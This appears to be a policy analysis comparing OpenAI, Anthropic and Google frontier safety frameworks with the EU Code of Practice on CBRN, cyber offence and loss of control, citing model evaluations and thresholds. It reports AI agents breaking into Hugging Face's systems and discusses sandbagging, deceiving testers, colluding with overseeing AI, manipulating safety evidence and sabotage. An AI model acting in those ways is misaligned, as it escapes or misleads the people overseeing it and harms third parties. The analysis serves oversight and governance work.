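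Anthropic relied heavily on people's judgments for this conclusion. Panels of experts and non-experts tried to use the model at different stages of weapons development and scored how much it helped. In a separate exercise, five PhD-level biologists worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours on a defensive problem, how to build resistance to engineered pathogens. Five biologists can reveal some of a model's weaknesses, but they are too few to estimate its uplift precisely.

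An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encourages Anthropic to run these human tests on a larger scale, develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. It also notes that the newest automated CB-2 test was from May 2026.

Anthropic treats models as having reached CB-1 because it cannot be confident that they haven't, not because it has seen a novice use Claude to make a weapon. Direct evidence about novices points to a smaller effect than the threshold describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

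One likely explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill that is hard to learn from written advice. A model may answer expert questions well and still leave a beginner unable to carry out the work. High scores on knowledge tests therefore don't prove uplift as OpenAI and Anthropic use the term in their novice thresholds, which require the person to succeed.

The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because participants used models from mid-2025 and several stronger generations have appeared since. The lack of a statistically significant result also does not rule out a modest benefit, and even a small increase in the number of capable attackers could matter when one attack might kill thousands. The trial did not test whether AI helps experts design something new, so it has little bearing on OpenAI's Critical threshold or Anthropic's CB-2.

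### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in April 2025 and made them a Research Category, giving two main reasons. It said that building a working nuclear weapon takes extensive classified knowledge beyond the basics in public sources, so a company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also said that a builder would need fissile material (the fuel for a nuclear explosion) and specialised equipment, which are hard to get.

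OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or speed up work on a nuclear one without detection, OpenAI suggests strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. But it has set no threshold for these risks, so no test result automatically triggers that response.

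The physical barriers are a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot could help an amateur build a nuclear bomb, but they matter much less for a state that already has the material and equipment and wants to work faster. They are also a poor reason to stop tracking radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need neither fissile material nor a bomb design. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and is studying nuclear risks first because it expects them to be much more severe.

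The classification of nuclear weapons information hinders testing, but Anthropic partly got around this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, so the agency could apply its knowledge without handing over weapons designs.

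In tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful nuclear queries and raised no false alarms. The test conversations were synthetic, so the figures may not hold for real users. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier was already checking Claude's traffic, with good early results. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* calls it an experimental addition to the company's safeguards.

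The classifier can detect a dangerous conversation, but it does not measure how much a model could help someone who got past it. Capability thresholds are meant to address that, and version 3 of the RSP has none for nuclear or radiological weapons. The earlier CBRN thresholds were already narrower in practice than their name suggests. Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 was a model that could raise a team of entry-level PhD biologists to the standard of a world-class state bioweapons programme. The new, narrower names therefore partly describe what Anthropic was already measuring.

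Anthropic's compliance framework has a broader stated scope, which includes radiological and nuclear threats. The Mythos 5.1 card lists the Code among the regimes the framework addresses, and applies CB-1 and CB-2 under both that framework and the RSP. But the card has no section on nuclear or radiological evaluations, so the classifier remains the clearest public evidence of how Anthropic handles these threats.

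OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework copies the Code's definition of CBRN risk with only minor wording changes, such as replacing "This includes" with "such as by". The definition covers all four kinds of weapon, accidents and every stage from design to use, but the framework's Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains the omission of radiological and nuclear threats with the same points about classified knowledge and physical barriers that it made in April 2025.

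OpenAI can argue that this satisfies the Code. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each risk, and Appendix 1.4 lists CBRN as one risk, not four. Under the recitals, signatories should also interpret any ambiguity in the appendix in light of both the probability and the severity of harm, and OpenAI has reasons to consider an AI-enabled nuclear attack improbable.

But OpenAI's position is weaker on severity, because OpenAI itself ranks nuclear risks well above radiological ones. Under the recitals, the Code should also be read in a way that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. A tier system that cannot account for nuclear or radiological capabilities does little to serve that purpose, so the AI Office would have good grounds to ask for more.

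Google's levels match the Code's list of weapons most closely, but they are very general. A single sentence covers all four weapon types, so the threshold does not show how much Google tests for nuclear or radiological scenarios, or what a model would have to do in those areas to reach it.

The industry has not yet agreed on a shared approach. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, aims to develop common threat models and evaluations for nuclear and radiological risks through its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. One of the workstream's examples is an attack on a facility that processes radioactive material. OpenAI's point about the difficulty of getting fissile material would not apply to such an attack, because the attacker would not need to build a bomb.

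### Accidents

The Code's entry covers biological accidents to which a model contributes, even if nobody intended harm. For example, a university laboratory might ask a model to plan an experiment with a dangerous virus, and the virus might escape because staff followed advice that contained a subtle error.

The companies would detect this danger only indirectly through their thresholds. A model that can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work can also guide a careless researcher, so a company would probably have noticed the capability. However, OpenAI's High threshold concerns the creation of "threats", Anthropic's thresholds concern weapons, and Google's lower level refers to attacks.

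The safeguards are even less suited to preventing accidents. Classifiers and refusals are designed to stop people with bad intentions. Vetted researchers may get a model with fewer restrictions, and although vetting can establish that they are legitimate, they can still cause an accident by trusting a wrong answer.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1's hard-to-catch errors as evidence that the model cannot replace a weapons expert, but in an ordinary laboratory the same errors can cause accidents. The Code lists unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, as sources of risk, which gives signatories a basis for assessing accidents separately. They would need to measure how often a model's laboratory advice is dangerously wrong and how often users fail to notice, which tests of how much a model helps attackers do not measure.

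## Cyber offence

The Code's entry on cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems. As in the CBRN entry, the risk is that a model may significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they can achieve. The entry's examples range from automatically discovering vulnerabilities to scaling up an attack.

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A software company has to find a security flaw in its product before fixing it. All three developers use this point in their cyber policies but draw different conclusions from it.

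### OpenAI's two thresholds and three tiers

OpenAI already had High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity when the Code appeared in July 2025. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. At this level, OpenAI mainly worries about many more attacks of the kinds that already happen.

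A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them (zero-day exploits). It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

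OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 defines cyber offence in nearly the same words as the Code. It reuses OpenAI's older High and Critical thresholds as the upper two of its three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold and adds only that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". This addition probably matters little, since a model that removes bottlenecks for a large criminal group would usually remove them for a small one too.

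OpenAI's Tier 1 is new and broad. It ranges from help no better than public sources to material technical assistance for active operations that use known methods. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A model in OpenAI's bottom tier could therefore be involved in some attacks that fit the Code's description of lower barriers.

OpenAI's thresholds also refer to how well defended the target is, while the Code's entry refers to how critical it is. A small water company can be critical and badly defended. If a model could automate attacks only on weakly defended targets, OpenAI could still rate it High, because the High threshold covers removing bottlenecks and lists automating attacks on better-defended targets only as an example. But the wording doesn't require OpenAI to give it that rating.

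| Document | Dates | Cyber threshold | What the company attaches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, High | April 2025, still in use in September 2026 | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, Critical | April 2025, still in use in September 2026 | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |
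| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, Tiers 1 to 3 | May 2026 | Tier 1 is new; Tiers 2 and 3 reuse High and Critical | Mitigations suited to the model's capability, with no separate list for each tier |
| Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, cyber uplift level 1 | April 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security Level 2+, safeguards and a safety case before external release |
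| Anthropic: RSP 2.2 | May 2025 to February 2026 | None; "Cyber Operations" under ongoing assessment | Expert consultation and testing |
| Anthropic: RSP 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 onwards | None | Nothing specific to cyber |

### Google's single level

Google has one cyber threshold, which is worded much more generally than OpenAI's and does not mention automation, unknown flaws or the target's defences. It is also broader than Google's CBRN level, which covers only help to actors with low to medium resources. A model that helped a state's hackers cause severe additional harm would reach the cyber level. This broad wording matches the Code's entry well, but it gives outsiders very little to check a model against.

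Google's security recommendation is harder to justify. At cyber uplift level 1, Google recommends protecting the model's weights at Security Level 2+, as it does at its CBRN level. Security Level 2+ is level 2 on the research organisation RAND's scale, plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

Google argues against stronger security for CBRN on the grounds that the actors most likely to benefit from a model are unable to steal it. It cannot rely on that argument for cyber, because it accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with cyber capabilities. Google instead argues that defenders can also automate their work and society can adapt to a theft, so the extra burden on innovation is "likely not warranted".

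The argument depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A state that stole the weights could immediately use the model to look for flaws, without safeguards. Defenders would have to find the same flaws, write repairs and persuade everyone affected to install them, which can take a long time for industrial equipment. Automated defence might eventually cancel out the attacker's advantage, but the theft would do the most damage in the months before that. Google does describe its recommendations as minimums and says its actual security may often exceed them.

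### Anthropic's missing threshold

No version of Anthropic's RSP from 2.2 to 3.4 has a formal cyber threshold. Version 2.2, which was in force when the Code appeared, separately listed capabilities that needed significant investigation, and "Cyber Operations" was the only entry. The entry described a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, which is close to the Code's description.

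Anthropic said it did not yet know where to set a threshold or what safeguards reaching it should trigger. It thought defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. In the meantime, it would consult experts, test its models, and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber skills. The tests could take place before or after deployment, whereas the Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

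The February 2026 rewrite removed even this entry. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and according to its changelog, none of the revisions added a cyber threshold.

In the same month as the rewrite, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reported that every member company had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Since the rewrite, this has been true of Anthropic, a member, only because of its compliance framework. The Forum also acknowledged that thresholds for these risks can be hard to set and evaluate, which partly justifies Anthropic's earlier caution.

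Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) lists cyber offence first among the framework's risks but doesn't describe the individual tiers, so it gives no cyber level to compare with OpenAI's or Google's.

The scale of harm is clearer. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic quotes the compliance framework's definition, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in financial damage. OpenAI's compliance document has almost the same figures, so both companies put numbers on harm. A cyber attack could easily exceed the financial figure without coming close to the existential or globally destabilising harms that the RSP is meant to address.

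### Who required the Mythos Preview restriction?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic instead offered it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for defensive security work only. Five months later OpenAI rated Astra Critical on evidence similar to Anthropic's test results.

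Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It assessed the model against all four of the policy's thresholds and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, which, if anything, weighed against the restriction.

The compliance framework could have required it, since the framework covers cyber offence and the system card includes tests carried out under it, but Anthropic does not give that as a reason. The Code could also have required it, because if Anthropic had judged the cyber risk of a general release unacceptable, it would have had to add safeguards or restrict the model. This duty already applied in April, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. There are signs that the Code's categories affected the testing. External testers, including government organisations, examined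 the model for the Code's four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, CBRN and harmful manipulation.

On the public evidence, Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. A critic could say that the RSP failed because it played no part in one of Anthropic's biggest release decisions. Anthropic's defenders could answer that the policy covers only the very worst outcomes and that the company acted responsibly without it.

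The defence is fair for April, but it doesn't cover the next model. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how capable a model must be before Anthropic restricts access again, or object if Anthropic decides not to. Oddly, Anthropic also chose exactly the kind of tiered access it had suggested in RSP 2.2, less than two months after deleting that passage.

Anthropic soon made the restriction a standing arrangement. In June it released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that Anthropic says block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

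The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities as one of the proposal's four categories. To support the proposal, Anthropic cited Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of high-severity flaws.

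Cyber offence is the only one of the Code's four systemic risks without a close counterpart in Anthropic's RSP, and Anthropic did not add it when it revised the policy again in July. Anthropic could argue that the RSP uses "catastrophic" for more extreme harms than a law should, which would explain the difference, but it did not give this explanation in the revision.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

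OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next morning. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

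For Critical models, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. But the framework calls for a halt, and some Astra training and testing continued, so whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads the rule.

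OpenAI could point out that the rule requires a halt only until the company has *specified* the safeguards, and that it published a list of stricter controls with its first warning. On that reading, the halt could end almost immediately, so the requirement to halt would have little effect. OpenAI would still not have been free to carry on as before, because the framework separately requires sufficient safeguards during development.

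The two-week pause in training is limited evidence of the threshold's effect. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training new models after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also describes the pause as a response to that incident. Astra was not involved in the incident, though the pause covered some of its training. The incident and the Critical warning both led to stricter controls, so it is hard to say how much delay the threshold alone would have caused.

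Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra pause might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That still seems a reasonable description of the stricter controls on Astra, though not of the whole pause. OpenAI estimated that the expanded monitoring under these controls added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

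By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra met the threshold. The model had a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

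This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples come from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether those examples were enough to infer "many", and it erred on the side of caution, as one would want a company to do when a threshold is vague.

OpenAI decided at the same time that Astra's safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model were good enough for release. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on further layers, such as separate classifiers and stricter limits for higher-risk accounts, to catch requests that Astra didn't refuse. It initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders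 wider access later.

OpenAI thus ended up with much the same arrangement as Anthropic, with cyber safeguards on the general version and fuller access for selected defenders, although only OpenAI had a formal threshold. The threshold mostly made a difference earlier in the process. It required OpenAI to act while Astra was still in development and to announce a rating that outsiders could compare with a definition published 16 months before.

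The definition did not change during these weeks. OpenAI gave no date for the rewrite it promised on 18 August, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the two conditions from April 2025.

### After the top tier

Astra appears to have reached Tier 3, the highest published cyber tier, so Measure 4.1 of the Code requires another tier above it. OpenAI did not discuss this consequence of the rating.

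Astra's safeguards don't affect whether it belongs in Tier 3, because that tier is defined entirely by what a model can do. Safeguards may still make the risk from a Tier 3 model acceptable. OpenAI could argue otherwise about the tier, since the Code allows tiers to take account of risk estimates as well as capabilities, but Tier 3 as written doesn't use risk estimates.

If OpenAI defined a new Tier 4, Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's Code would also require it to outline the tier's safeguards and forecast when it will have a model that goes beyond Tier 3. OpenAI could give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Measure 1.3 would require a new version number, a date, and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

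The estimate may be the most useful part. OpenAI published its tiers on 28 May 2026, when its best cyber models were rated High, the equivalent of Tier 2. It issued its first warning about Astra ten weeks later. A forecast in May of when a model would pass Tier 2 would have shown regulators whether OpenAI expected this. The evaluator METR (2025) included a section on "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a sample framework based largely on the Code. OpenAI's public document has no such section, though the Code doesn't require companies to publish more than a summary.

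Defining Tier 4 is harder, because Tier 3 already describes a model that can break into many hardened systems unaided. OpenAI could define Tier 4 by scale, for instance as a model that can attack hundreds of organisations at once while their defenders respond. It could also split Tier 3, which a model can reach in two ways. One is finding and exploiting flaws, which most of the published evidence on Astra concerns. The other is planning and carrying out a whole novel attack from a general goal. This second ability could become Tier 4 if Astra does not already have it, but OpenAI has not published a clear result on that.

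A split would be quick, but the next model could pass the new tier within months. OpenAI would then have to make another split, and each time it would be describing a danger shortly before or after building the model that poses it. The Code requires safeguards and a forecast to prevent this, but that only works if the next tier is far enough away to plan for.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has added the tier, though the AI Office may have received an updated version. In its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI refers only to the Preparedness Framework, not to the Frontier Governance Framework or the Code.

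Google could face the same problem sooner, because its public framework has only one cyber level, cyber uplift level 1. Once a Google model reached that level, the framework would have no higher cyber threshold.

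## Loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as an outcome in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company can test for CBRN and cyber risks by asking a model for the kind of help an attacker would want. It has no equally direct test for loss of control, because that outcome depends on the company's own safeguards failing, perhaps with a later model. It therefore has to look for abilities and behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and the three companies have chosen different ones.

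The European Commission's text names several possible causes. A model might have goals that conflict with what people want, deceive them, seek power or resist attempts to change its goals. It might also reason about itself, copy itself, improve itself or build other AI systems on its own. Self-replication is a capability, power-seeking is a propensity, and deception can be either. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists capabilities, such as evading oversight and automating AI research, separately from propensities, such as "colluding" with other AI systems.

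Propensities are harder than capabilities to turn into thresholds. Testers can establish that a model has a capability from one success at a difficult task, but even after it behaves well a thousand times, they know little about how it will behave elsewhere, especially if it can recognise a test. The Code's rules for evaluations therefore require signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by "sandbagging" (deliberately doing worse than it could).

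All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI and Google treat deception more tentatively, and none of the current voluntary policies has a threshold for self-replication.

| Part of the Code's entry | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework v2 | Google: Frontier Safety Framework v3.1 | Anthropic: RSP v3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement and automated AI research | Tracked Category with High and Critical thresholds | Two CCLs for machine-learning research | Threshold for automated research |
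| Deception and evasion of oversight | Research Categories: Long-range Autonomy, Sandbagging, Undermining Safeguards | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
| Replication and resistance to shutdown | Research Category: Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | No separate level | No separate threshold |

### Automated AI research

OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that if AI research sped up enough, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people could identify and reduce them, including risks to human control of the AI system itself. The connection between faster research and loss of control is indirect, because a model can speed up research while doing exactly what people ask, and a model that is useless for research could still resist being shut down. These thresholds therefore give warning of only one route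 to loss of control.

| Threshold | What counts | Baseline | What the company attaches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Help equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Strong security |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |
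| Google: acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | "Historical rates" | Security Level 3, safeguards and a safety case |
| Google: automation level 1 | The model can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities | Roughly the cost of the human team | Security Level 4, safeguards and a safety case |
| Anthropic: substitution | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers | Costs within a factor of five | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments |
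| Anthropic: acceleration | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Progress without significant help from AI | The same as for substitution |

OpenAI and Anthropic both set numerical thresholds for the speed of progress, but OpenAI's is much higher. If an improvement takes 20 weeks at the baseline rate, it would take 10 weeks at Anthropic's doubled rate, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires 4. This comparison is rough because the baselines differ. OpenAI promises to halt, but at a point that may be far off, while Anthropic's threshold comes sooner but doesn't require a halt.

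OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator because the company can confirm it only after months of very fast progress. Its leading indicator is the superhuman research agent, which could reveal the danger earlier.

Google's acceleration level has no such alternative. A model reaches it only if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. Past this level, high-risk internal uses need approval, including automating machine-learning research. But Google will already have used the model in that way by the time it reaches the level. Google's alert thresholds should provide some warning, and its automation level is based on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it.

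Google also plans to use its own research progress as evidence. For most risks, it has to assume that outsiders might work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. But it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so its own experience is a reasonable guide.

Google recommends more security for both of its research levels than for its weapons or cyber attack levels, reasoning that a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. It recommends only Security Level 3 for the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into research workflows, which makes the weights of any single model less valuable. It recommends Security Level 4 for the automation level, but only if the whole field adopts it. Anthropic likewise recommends roughly this level of security for the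 industry but does not include it in its own plans.

### Anthropic's moving threshold

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. When the Code appeared, the RSP had one level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. The February 2026 rewrite left a single threshold at the top of the range. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would partly reverse that change.

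The company clarified the remaining threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July. The company must compare the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them, over at least three generations of models. Hiring more staff or buying more computing power does not count towards the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

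In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the acceleration test would not be met if AI tools did a large share of the research but ideas also became harder to find, so that overall progress stayed constant, because the pace might simply continue as before. That makes sense for detecting runaway self-improvement, but less sense as a test for loss of control. People at such a company would depend on AI for their research, and might understand less of it, even though the pace had not changed. The substitution test would cover the company only once AI could replace its entire research staff.

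Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Among other objections, METR thought Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of its models was weak evidence because of its sample size and wording.

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Because the factor was so close to two, whether it had done so depended heavily on the choice of baseline.

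### The November 2026 finding

Anthropic's public position changed within about two weeks. In a securities filing on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

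METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) between the last two filings. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the summary of the results in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase.

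METR's estimate supports Anthropic's finding but doesn't settle it. The central figure is right at the threshold, and a good part of the range is below it. METR had much better access than most outside evaluators, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

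Anthropic can count the threshold as met if it expects a doubling, which is sensible for a danger that shows up late in the data. This also makes the finding harder to check, since METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' work.

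Anthropic's illustration of a doubling helps explain why. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must run two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important for finding better algorithms. With the same computing power, doubling the rate would then take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times (three squared). The labour needed also grows over time as researchers use up the easier ideas, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten times.

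Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up. This fits the estimate, but METR's criticism of the earlier staff survey is a reason not to rely on such reports. If Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic's threshold is well above OpenAI's High threshold, which requires only the equivalent of one good assistant per researcher.

Anthropic warns in the filing that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes as Claude does more of the work, and that people may find those processes hard to understand and control. But the November finding does not mean that people have lost control of Anthropic's models.

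Anthropic's main response is a plan to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular assessments of how its models tend to behave, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than its bug bounty participants do. According to its policy page, Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. Williams and Freund describe the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets.

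Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue convincingly that its models have no dangerous goals and that even its chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence, because by then they might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment.

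Two firmer duties in the RSP depend on "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers such a model, and its conditional promises to delay development apply only if it has such a model or will have one soon. A finding that the threshold has been met based on future models does not clearly make any existing model highly capable, so Anthropic can meet the threshold as a company before the duty of outside review begins. METR has already reviewed part of the August report, so this gap will matter more if Anthropic becomes less willing to invite reviewers.

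### Deception and evasion of oversight

OpenAI divides this part of the Code's entry among several Research Categories. Long-range Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging covers models that perform differently in safety tests than in real use. Undermining Safeguards covers models that act against the protections placed on them, including by deceiving people or cooperating with the AI systems meant to oversee them.

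None of these has a High or Critical threshold, but OpenAI lists a possible response to each. If it suspects sandbagging, it can find a better way of testing or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. For the other two, OpenAI would require a report on its safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category. Those safeguards would have to withstand any ability or tendency to undermine them that tests had found in the model.

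OpenAI's leading models have met that condition since at least February 2026, when the company began treating them as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI treats deception as making other dangers worse, and is particularly concerned about models that combine autonomy with the cyber skills to get past its technical controls. A highly deceptive model with no High rating would be studied further, but safeguards would not be required.

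Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL requires no second capability. A model reaches it when it knows enough about its own situation, and is good enough at avoiding basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out" it significantly undermining human control. Google must then reassess the risk periodically. It can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities.

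That second option has no equivalent in Google's rules for misuse. A model that could help build a chemical weapon remains dangerous however well it behaves, because an attacker may trick or steal it. With misalignment, the danger comes from the model's own tendencies, so evidence about them can reasonably count, although a stealthy model would be better able to distort this kind of evidence than any other.

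Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raised the chances of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic only has to believe that the system could do this if it were directed towards that goal, not that it already has that goal.

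The same model could therefore fall below the threshold when used as a customer-service chatbot and above it when used by the team that trains its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first at AI companies, because models there could affect how those companies train later systems and the evidence they use to judge their safety.

Anthropic rates the potential harm much higher than Google does. Google uses a TCL for a model that might undermine human control, which places it in Google's lower class of danger, while Anthropic places sabotage among the risks of global catastrophe. This is partly because Google's threshold covers milder cases, but a model that undermined human control at a major AI company could do more than moderate damage.

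At this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities, propensities and monitoring in its Risk Reports, along with the overall level of risk. It recommends that all developers also make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, that argument can rest on what the models cannot do. As they improve, it will have to rely more on monitoring, access limits, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people.

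Like Google, Anthropic and OpenAI assess some internal use of their models. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers released models, but in some cases it also covers internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

### Google's revisions

Google has reorganised this part of its framework more than the others. Version 2.0, from February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. Version 3.0, from September 2025, widened this to misalignment in general, including models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The Code, published two months earlier, uses the same three verbs.

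Google still labelled misalignment as exploratory at that point. In version 3.1 of its framework (April 2026), it merged misalignment with machine-learning research, created the TCL and set out how it would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

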